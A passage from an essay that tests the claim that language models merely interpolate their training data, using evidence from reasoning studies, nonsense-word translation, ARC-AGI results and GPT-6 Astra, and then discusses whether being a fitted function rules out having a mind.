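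These mistakes are just what local interpolation predicts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The theorem guarantees good performance when Δ is small. In the test on new combinations, Δ is 1, and the theorem's upper bound on the loss is at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the theorem is consistent with any performance on the new combinations, including perfect performance.

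The small number of combinations is a better explanation for the failure. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, networks trained on a few dozen tasks memorised them, while those trained on tens of thousands learned the general method. Training on three combinations of two operations does very little to make a network learn how to combine operations in general. The result is good evidence about training with little variety, but large models are pre-trained on far more varied text.

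Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned an unseen combination when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. They take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. But a model without the earlier training would presumably need many more examples, so that training had probably taught the models something reusable.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke also argues, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us about reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this, since they saw the same trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after further training on the puzzles. Goedecke's other objection is that shifting letters is computation and not reasoning, because the task never requires choosing between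 approaches or going back to try another. This is a fair point about the word "reasoning", but a system that can't combine two simple operations would have trouble with harder problems too.

Studies that control the training data can also find the opposite. Millière and Buckner report a study of models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are next to each other, as in "the keys are". These models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the subject from the verb, though they had not seen this word order in training and the nearest noun would often suggest the wrong form. Together, this study and the letter puzzles suggest that whether a model handles unfamiliar cases depends on how well the rule suits the model and how varied the examples are.

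### Football in nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested models on text unlike anything in any corpus. They replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives with random but pronounceable strings, and kept the word order, the numbers, small words such as "the" and "which", and endings such as "-ed". They asked models to translate the result into normal English.

One passage came from a sports article about American football that ESPN published on the day of the test, so the model could not have trained on it. The writer worried that the Pittsburgh Steelers were paying too much for a player called Smith after one unusually good year. The nonsense version included "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the subject and got many of the details right, but not all of them:

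| Original | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|
| 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Dolphins | 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles |
| The Steelers are acquiring him at his peak | The Giants are after him at his next game |
| Seven years of relative mediocrity before that | Earlier seasons of steady growth |
| He was underpaid on his old contract | His team put him on waivers, a step towards releasing him |
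| A one-year extension for $12 million | A one-year deal for $12 million |

Gemini recovered the topic, the player's statistics and the contract, but lost the writer's argument. It replaced mediocrity with steady growth, which removed the warning about Smith. The wrong details are all things sports writers often say, which fits DeLong's claim that a model's output summarises what people typically say in similar situations.

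But the nonsense passage is similar to other football reports only under some measures. Four of the twelve words in the phrase about receptions were changed, so by the number of differing words, it is exactly as close to "in which he baked 88 scones for 884 guests with the vicar" as to the original. But sentences with this frame and two numbers of about this size are much more often about football than baking. A program that searched its training text for the same frame and filled the gaps with the words found there most often could well have produced "receptions" and "yards".

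Such a program would have more trouble with the rest of the passage. The string "weash" stands for "year" in three phrases, about Smith's career year, the seven mediocre years and the one-year extension. Gemini translated it as "season", "seasons" and "year", which have compatible meanings and suit their sentences. To do this, a model has to treat the repeated string as one unknown and find a meaning that works everywhere, much like solving a crossword. A similarity measure that did the same would have to ignore which nouns and verbs appear but compare how they relate to each other across the passage.

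If this is interpolation, the measure of similarity captures most of what people usually mean by understanding a sentence. One could test the claim with a measure fixed in advance by counting how often each frame of small words and endings occurs in a corpus and predicting that models will translate passages with common frames more accurately. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a separate network to measure how similar the translations were to the originals, which shows how good the translations are but not how far the nonsense text is from training text.

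In a second example, restoring one familiar word greatly changed the result. In a Reddit post written a few days before the test, someone asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe. When the researchers put back the word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about a Dutch smoked meat from the sandwich section and got nearly everything right, but chose beef instead of pork.

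In the most extreme case, they replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro recovered the main point, that federal law overrides state law. It also correctly named Massachusetts, but it wrote about labels on cigarette packets when the original was about hearing aids. Nothing in the blanks identifies Massachusetts, so the model must have drawn on related text from its training, and possibly on the passage itself, since it comes from the supplement to a published paper.

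Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give a few illustrative cases and describe their full results as forthcoming. The examples show that models can do this, but not how often they succeed. They are strong evidence against the idea that a model needs familiar words nearby, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it fills gaps with what is typical. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas would themselves call such gap-filling pattern-matching, and they believe people do it too.

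### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence functions offer a more direct way to find out which training texts a model relies on for an answer. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Without this correction, the formula is a dot product of two lists of slopes, like the dot products Domingos adds up to get his kernel. A document has a large influence if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable.

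In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to large language models. They found that the most influential training texts for a small model often shared words with its output, while those for larger models were more often related in theme. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with mathematical ones. The influential documents often contained the fact needed for a factual question, but for a mathematical question they tended to show a procedure for solving that kind of problem.

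Suppose a model is asked for the slope of the line through (3, 4) and (7, 12), which is (12 − 4)/(7 − 3), or 2. An influential document might work out the slope through (1, 2) and (4, 11), which is 3. If the model averaged the answers in such documents, it would be wrong unless they happened to average 2. The method of dividing the change in y by the change in x does carry over from the document.

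This evidence supports distinguishing two cases within DeLong's account. For facts such as his archive.org address, a model depends on documents that contain the answer. In the mathematical cases, it depends on the training text for methods. The evidence is limited because the formula is an approximation and researchers can search only a sample of the training text. It also doesn't show what the network computes when it answers, only which documents helped shape the parameters.

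### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A person who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model can also score badly on a test of an ability it has, or score well without having the ability.

A model can score well on a test without having the ability it measures if the questions, or something close to them, were in its training text. Researchers call this contamination. Among their nonsense-word tests, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had models play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text game written in invented words. Models with web access can find dictionaries of these words that players have put online. Models without it can't translate the words at all until they have played the game. One such model learned from its own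 attempts that, for example, "dape" is a valid command. A researcher who tested only models with web access could easily have concluded that they had worked out the meanings of words they had looked up.

A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Chen and colleagues gave o3-mini the same enciphered words with a different prompt, which told it to identify a strategy first and then solve the problem. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. They attributed the drop to answers in the wrong format. With less reasoning, the model scored 72% under the same prompt. Someone who saw only the 24.6% score might have concluded that o3-mini can't decode rare shifts.

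The way a question is asked can change the content of the answers as well as their format. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict others. Telling a model the correct type of curve improved its predictions, and naming the wrong type made them worse, even though the points were the same. Asking for all the values at once, instead of one at a time, produced smoother curves that fit the given points less closely. The order of the points also affected the predictions. A kernel smoother gives the same prediction whatever the order of its data, so the models weren't just smoothing the points in the prompt.

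Changes in format can't explain every frequency effect. The model o1 decoded 92% of probable sentences but 47% of improbable ones, even though the task and the form of the answer were the same. This is solid evidence that what is common in text still influences a model that can carry out the procedure.

Errors on less typical cases don't prove that the model lacks the procedure. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe studies in which nearly all adults could correctly say what makes a number even, yet often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. They also said that any three-sided shape is a triangle, but left out lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set. If such errors proved that a system had no general rule, these adults would have no concept of an even number.

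## Whether the predicted limits have appeared

In April 2025, DeLong made two predictions based on the function view. The first was that spending more on language models might give "a finer and finer interpolation", but very probably with limits. The second was that reinforcement learning has much the same effect as a well-worded prompt. He describes the training text as "internet dreck" containing "veins of gold", and thinks both methods work by moving a prompt into one of those veins.

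The first prediction has no date or number, so it is compatible with almost any rate of progress. It is easier to test together with the second. DeLong quoted the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as a sign that adding parameters and text was approaching its limits. But Raschka also wrote that OpenAI's o3 model showed considerable room for improvement through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only steers prompts towards good training text, that improvement should soon run out too.

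One well-known test supports DeLong on scaling alone. Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few coloured grids and what a hidden rule turns them into. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers scaled up ordinary language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, and scores rose from 0% to only around 10%. Chollet expects his readers to score above 95%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, which reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000.

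### Training on answers instead of text

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of solution that ended in a correct answer. Unlike pre-training, this process doesn't aim to match human text.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model has two methods. It guesses 70% of the time, and 10% of its guesses are right. Otherwise it works out 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, or 340 + 68, and gets 408 in 90% of cases. Its average success rate J is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34. If pₛ is the probability of method s and Rₛ is that method's success rate, the slope of J with respect to the method's score is

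pₛ(Rₛ − J)

| Method | Probability | Success rate | Slope | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.70 | 10% | −0.168 | 0.625 |
| Split the sum | 0.30 | 90% | +0.168 | 0.375 |

Further steps push the second method towards 100%, even if most people in the training text guessed, because the formula doesn't refer to human text. The model also wrote the solutions itself, so after a few rounds it is learning from strings that may appear nowhere in the corpus.

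DeLong describes reinforcement learning as "altering the domain word-sequence", which means changing the prompt. Prompt engineering does that, but reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters instead, which produces a different function. His second prediction therefore misdescribes the method. A weaker version could still be right. Training can only reward solutions that the model sometimes writes, so it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers disagree about this.

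One way to test whether the training added new abilities is to give the earlier model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, 256 attempts give a 92% chance. If the earlier model eventually solves everything that the later one solves on the first attempt, the training seems only to have made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

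This test can overstate or understate what the earlier model could do. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once, even if it can't solve the problem. But suppose a proof takes ten steps and the earlier model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in ten million attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in 60% of them. The earlier model could produce every step, but in practice nobody would have got the whole proof from it. A softmax gives every string some probability, so any ability counts as already present unless the test limits the number of attempts.

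### One function applied thousands of times

A network as deep as GPT-3 can do at most 96 layers of calculation in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it applies the same function 10,000 times, and each application can use the results of earlier ones. The longest possible chain of calculation is then 960,000 layers.

This greatly increases what a model could do by interpolation. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups, and someone swaps the cups in pairs. There are 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of fifty swaps, so no training text could cover them. Averaging the outcomes of similar sequences wouldn't help much either, because a single different swap can put the ball somewhere else. But a model can write down where the ball is after each swap:

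| Cups swapped | Ball is now under |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | cup 3 |
| 2 and 3 | cup 2 |
| 1 and 2 | cup 1 |
| 1 and 3 | cup 3 |

Each line depends only on the ball's last position and the next swap. With three positions and three possible swaps, there are only nine cases, which a training text could easily contain. A model could therefore look up every step among stored examples and still give the right answer for a sequence of swaps unlike any in its training text. So even if DeLong were right about how a model produces each token, the model's final answer need not be an average of the answers to similar questions.

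Mistakes add up over long chains of steps, though. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never.

### Collapse on long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, described a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* A model that followed a correct procedure but made occasional errors would also fail once a puzzle became long enough, so a collapse doesn't show that the model has no procedure. Other researchers found that models were unreliable even when they had the right algorithm and enough computation to carry it out, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than finding them.

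Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the Apple results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results, so he apparently had no repeat of the experiment to cite. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks Apple's researchers found the maximum number of steps those models' training had prepared them to follow. He says newer models can follow more steps, though the improvement is uneven.

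### Reasoning that a row of dots can replace

If a model relies on its written steps the way the cup example suggests, wrong steps should lead to wrong answers. But Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Even when trained only on correct steps, the model sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

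In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. A dot can't record an intermediate result, but it gives the network one more position at which to calculate. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

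So a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached an answer, as Claude's account of carrying the one suggested. But these experiments don't show that the models averaged over similar problems, because a network can carry out a correct procedure in its internal vectors and write something else. Even if 30% to 60% of the written steps have almost no effect, the rest have more.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the steps a model writes add text to its context that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mumble to jog their memories. This is close to DeLong's second prediction, except that the model writes the steering prompt itself. Approximate retrieval would explain why models have improved so much at programming and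 mathematics, where there are many worked examples and a computer can check the results. But a model trained on checkable answers is also rewarded for learning a general procedure, so the improvement doesn't favour either explanation. To distinguish the two, Kambhampati would have to say in advance which problems are too far from the training text for retrieval to work.

### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

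Chollet designed his puzzles as this kind of test. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcaster Patel asked him in 2024 whether a language model might score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year. Chollet doubted it, but o3 had passed 80% by the end of 2024. He had also said that a high score wouldn't impress him if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to tasks that were truly new to it.

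His caution about similar puzzles was reasonable. The best language-model approach at the time, by Jack Cole, scored 35% with a 240-million-parameter model trained on millions of generated puzzles and then again on each test puzzle. Chollet said the score was 1% or 2% without that last step. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. A small, specialised network can therefore do well on the first set without being good at new puzzles in general.

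ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take more deliberate thought, about five minutes each for the people in Chollet's tests. Ordinary language models scored roughly 0%, and o3 scored in the low double digits at reasonable cost. Chollet concludes in his textbook that solving the set would take more than the methods of the time. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both sets. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto calls its cost per task negligible. That makes it much harder to raise the objection Chollet had made to o3's expensive result, that it looked more like brute force than intelligence.

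### Games without instructions

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games. The player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The score therefore isn't the share of games solved. A model could finish every level and still score 25%.

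| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at release | below 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that runs a model and controls what goes into its context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports both of Astra's scores on a set of games that isn't fully public. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the higher score cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

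The two scores in a comparison shared widely after the launch, 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months. Two of the same settings had already tripled GPT-5.6's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

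Astra had the same parameters in both tests, so the gap between its two scores comes from memory. As with the even process, a model can only use what is still in its context. Keeping old reasoning gives the model no information about how to play a particular game, unlike a harness described in The Decoder. Researchers wrote that harness by hand for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's settings, by contrast, worked across the whole test.

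### What Astra did in the games

Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote the rules of each game in compact logical form and invented a shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. In one game it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a single short line. This resembles the cup example, but the state is far more complicated and the player has to discover the rules first.

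Copying moves from similar games would be a poor way to do this, because the player first has to find out what each control does. Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning only interpolates. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he considers the result a vindication of his long campaign for systems that build symbolic models of the world. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and complains that scientists know little about how Astra works. We don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on, so we can't rule out that it had practised on many similar games, a possibility Chollet warned about. Such practice would make the games more familiar, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each one.

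Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when the games came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards general intelligence. By that standard, set before the results were in, the six months to September 2026 brought real progress, though ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

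### Whether adaptation explains the gains

Chollet argues in his textbook that a trained network on its own can only retrieve the programs it has stored, and that the gains since 2024 come from adaptation while the system is working on a problem. This explanation leaves his view of neural networks mostly intact. All the top entries in the 2024 ARC competition used some form of this adaptation, and he wrote that o3 showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence".

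Chollet counts two very different methods as adaptation. In test-time training, which Cole used, the system adjusts its parameters for each puzzle, so it no longer computes one fixed function. In search, the system explores many possible steps or solutions, and Chollet counts written reasoning as one form of this. The parameters can stay fixed during search, in which case the fitted function proposes every step. The search then succeeds only if the function's proposals are good enough, so the function deserves some of the credit for the result.

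Constantin reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, which further complicates the explanation. That setting leaves little room for a long search before each move. Astra could still keep the result of every action in context, so it may well have adapted to each game. If it did, it adapted mostly by applying a fixed function to a growing record of play, which Chollet's textbook says such a function can't do.

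### Answers that nobody had written

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the model only summarised what people typically say, as DeLong suggests, it would have described the problem as open. Most proofs probably combine known techniques, but combining them correctly takes more than averaging over what mathematicians have written.

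Some AI successes in mathematics depend on other software, such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. Kambhampati and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both point out that such software guides many systems and checks their output. Bubeck says the OpenAI model didn't use Lean for this proof. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can check the proof but can't see how the model found it. The result also makes the evidence Ord gave in 2024 out of date, since apparently no AI system had produced a new result in mathematics by then.

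### Seven champions

DeLong's own results have been less impressive. *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks* (February 2026) describes how DeLong asked ChatGPT for the seven champions who fight beside Duncan the Tall in the television series *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms*. The first list was nearly right, but it included Prince Maekar, who fights on the other side, and left out Humfrey Beesbury.

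ChatGPT's later lists were worse. They included Willem Wylde, another opponent, changed Robyn Rhysling's name to "Ryswell", and replaced one member of the Fossoway family with his cousin. ChatGPT got only two of the seven opponents right. When DeLong typed in the correct list of champions, it told him he was close and gave a wrong correction. He counts nine failures in a row.

DeLong explains the errors by saying that the model looks for the most similar token sequences in its training data, picks one, and continues as its author would have. In 2025 he said that it averages the similar sequences. Neither version explains this case well, because the training data, as DeLong notes, contain many copies of the right list and few of any wrong one. A model that picked a similar passage, or averaged several, should usually have got the names right.

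There are other possible explanations. Many of those copies may have appeared with the television series, after developers had collected the model's training text. Once a wrong name is in the conversation, the model is also more likely to repeat it, through the kind of copying that induction heads perform. One error began with DeLong's question, where dictation wrote out a punctuation mark as "Comma" and the word looked like a knight's name. ChatGPT then supplied a "Ser Humfrey Cafferen" to match.

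Models still fail in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored only 54 on a test of factual recall and hallucination with a scale from −100 to +100. But in his reply to the economist John Quiggin, who had compared OpenAI's research tool to a well-read junior co-author, DeLong exempts "specified domains" and accepts that models have succeeded at programming. His 2025 forecast contained no such exemption.

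### How much of the forecast is left

Scaling pre-training alone reached limits on Chollet's first test, as DeLong expected. His wider forecast has failed so far, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning took models well past those limits in the areas he now exempts. Scores on general tests were still rising in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on one such index. There may be a higher limit, but DeLong gave no way to tell where it would be.

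If Astra's notes or a new proof are treated as points on some very complicated surface, no success could count as evidence against the function view. The fallback claim that a model interpolates each token is more definite, but it no longer supports a forecast of limits, because the cup example shows that such a model could still follow a procedure of any length.

A narrower version still predicts that models will be reliable where there are many examples or where a computer can check the answers, and unreliable elsewhere. Marcus similarly expects Astra to do best in checkable subjects and to have many problems in open-ended tasks. DeLong's seven champions fit this version reasonably well, since the names do not follow from any rule. The narrower version would be wrong if models trained mainly on mathematics and programming became equally reliable in subjects where a computer cannot check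 the answers.

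## Does being a fitted function rule out being a mind?

The shortest route from DeLong's description of language models to the conclusion that they have no minds is this argument:

1. A language model is only a fitted function from strings to continuations.
2. Nothing that is only such a function has a mind.
3. So a language model has no mind.

DeLong doesn't set the argument out this way, but does call it "very clear" that these systems aren't brains. For the argument to work, "only" must mean the same thing in both premises.

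One could similarly argue that a symphony has no melody, because a performance of it is only vibrating air and nothing that is only vibrating air has a melody. If "only" means that the performance consists of nothing but vibrating air, the first premise is true, but the second is false because some vibrating air does have a melody. Reading "only" to mean that the air vibrates without any musical pattern makes the second premise true but the first false.

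The same problem affects the argument that a language model is only a fitted function, and that nothing that is only a fitted function is a mind. If "only" means that the fitted function determines every probability the model produces, the first premise is true, but the second needs support because the process that computes the function might involve beliefs or reasoning. If "only" means that the model has no beliefs, reasoning or anything else mental, the second premise is true by definition, but the first assumes the conclusion.

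"Function" is ambiguous too. In mathematics, a function is a set of pairs, each matching an input to an output. Such a set has no mind because it doesn't do anything. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the bare model as a function that "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system", and thinks it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. But a chatbot is a running computer program, which computes a function rather than being a set of pairs.

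### What training rewards and what it produces

One defence of the second premise is that engineers train language models to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all the models do, and they therefore can't reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They say it ignores post-training, which optimises models for other things, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

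The point about post-training is the weaker of the two. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model tuned on human ratings is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only "slightly perturbed". That description fits the chatbots of 2022 better than newer models trained on checkable answers. But a sceptic could repeat the fallacy with a different training objective by saying that the newer models do nothing except produce tokens that score well.

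Confusing what a system was optimised for with how it works is a more serious mistake. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but that doesn't describe how an eye forms an image. Nanda's network learned modular addition because training lowered its loss on a table of sums. Nobody could have learned from the loss that the network would do this by rotating angles.

Some arguments from a model's design to its limits are good. Millière and Buckner mention proofs that transformers can't compute certain things under stated constraints. A similar proof about belief would first need a mathematical definition of belief. A fallacious argument can also have a true conclusion, so a language model might still be unable to reason.

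### Brains as fitted functions

What a person does when touching a hot pan depends on the heat and on the state of their nervous system. The same is true of anything else they do, so we can write

(response, new state) = F(input, old state)

If the brain is partly random, F gives probabilities, as a language model does, instead of a single response. If being describable by such a function ruled out having a mind, people would not have minds.

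A defender of the exclusion argument could answer that the important word is "fitted", because engineers fit a language model to data and nobody fits a brain. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains also work by fitting, and that both brains and artificial networks adjust huge numbers of connections to match densely sampled experience, then handle new cases by interpolating between old ones. By their count, a cubic millimetre of the cerebral cortex contains about 300 million adjustable connections. At that density, a cube of cortex about 8 millimetres across would have as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters, although a biological connection is far more complicated than a parameter.

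Statistics textbooks warn that a model with very many adjustable weights will memorise noise and predict badly. Hasson and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. They trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range very well but failed outside it. They then trained it on 30,000 points from an irregular curve between −15 and 15, and it predicted new points across that whole range, although no simple rule had produced the curve. A learner trained on nearly every kind of situation it will meet rarely has to predict beyond its training data.

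People are worse at recognising faces from groups they have seldom seen, and Hasson and colleagues say that a network trained only on Western faces would likewise do badly on East Asian ones. They take this as a sign that the brain specialises in the faces a person usually sees and hasn't learned an ideal model of all faces.

Hasson and colleagues used artificial networks in their demonstrations, which therefore show that fitting could explain much of perception, but not that it does. They also expect human thought to go further, since people do mathematics, invent stories and look for the laws behind what they observe, none of which seems within reach of interpolation. DeLong could therefore accept that recognising a face is interpolation and keep the word "thinking" for the rest. But Hasson and colleagues add that the rest must arise from the same fitted connections, because the brain has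 nothing else to produce it. If they are right, a fitted system can think, though it doesn't follow that fitting a system to text will make it think.

### State, learning and bodies

Brains also differ from language models in ways that may matter more. A brain's state keeps changing, even in a dark and silent room. A bare language model has no changing state, because the same context always gives the same probabilities. A chatbot does have one, its transcript, which takes the place of the state in the formula above. But the transcript doesn't change between messages, and it contains much less than a brain's state.

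The brain also adjusts its connections throughout life, with no separate periods of training and testing, as Hasson and colleagues point out. Engineers normally fix a language model's parameters before anyone uses it, which limits what the model can come to know. But continual learning is harder to see as a condition for having a mind, because a person whose brain injury prevents lasting new memories can still hold a conversation and want food.

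Most artificial networks also lack bodies, so they can't move around to get a better look at something, or change the world and see what happens. A child learning to walk, by contrast, finds out immediately whether a step worked. Hasson and colleagues think that giving networks bodies and letting them interact with one another might narrow the gap with brains.

These are good reasons to doubt that a language model has a mind like ours, but they replace the exclusion argument instead of defending it. A robot could have a body, learn all its life and never stop changing state, and the formula above would describe it just as well as it describes a person or a chatbot. If someone thinks that such a robot could have a mind but a language model doesn't, their reason must be that the model has no body or no lasting memory, not that it is a function.

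### What, how and in what material

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. We can say what it computes and why, by what procedure it does so, and in what material. The sum 36 + 59 shows how two systems can agree at one level and differ at the others:

| Level | A schoolchild | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| What is computed | The sum, 95 | The sum, 95 |
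| Procedure | Adds the columns and carries the one | Combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit |
| Material | Neurons | Computer chips |

The phrase "a function from strings to continuations" describes only what a language model computes. DeLong also claims that the model averages over similar texts. This is a claim about how the model computes, so it needs evidence from inside trained networks, and that evidence is mixed.

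Theories of mind differ over what a system needs to have a mind. If behaving in the right way is enough for having beliefs, only the function the system computes matters. If belief requires the right kind of internal state, how the system computes that function matters too. If only living tissue can think, what the system is made of settles the question. Calling a language model a function doesn't show whether it meets any of these requirements, because every candidate for a mind computes some function.

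Hasson and colleagues doubt that the levels separate so neatly in a brain, where the layout of a circuit is closely tied to what it computes. They separate more easily in a language model, since engineers can run the same parameters on different chips.

### A machine that stores every conversation

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment shows why procedure might matter. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

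In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep that side's personality consistent, they might give it the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores these conversations and uses them to reply to a judge. If the judge types "Hello", the machine finds all the stored conversations that start with "Hello", picks one at random and prints its second line, perhaps "Who's that?". If the judge then types "Your nephew", the machine finds the conversations that start with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, such as "You never call".

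Block's machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour by using a list of replies its programmers wrote, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is clever, because the grandmasters thought of the moves.

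No one could build this machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Block considers this objection and replies that the definition was meant as an account of what intelligence is, so it fails if an unintelligent machine that meets it is logically possible.

If Block is right, a real Aunt Bertha and the machine could respond in the same way to everything anyone might type for an hour, yet only Aunt Bertha would be intelligent. Good conversation is therefore not proof of a mind. Their shared function doesn't rule out a mind either, since Aunt Bertha has one.

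Some philosophers reject Block's view that processing matters. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot could behave in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. On that view, we should judge a language model by what it can do, not by how engineers produced it. The exclusion argument fails whether or not Block is right, because being a fitted function is no obstacle to being a mind if only behaviour matters, and if processing matters too, we can't infer what the processing is from the fact that the model is a fitted function.

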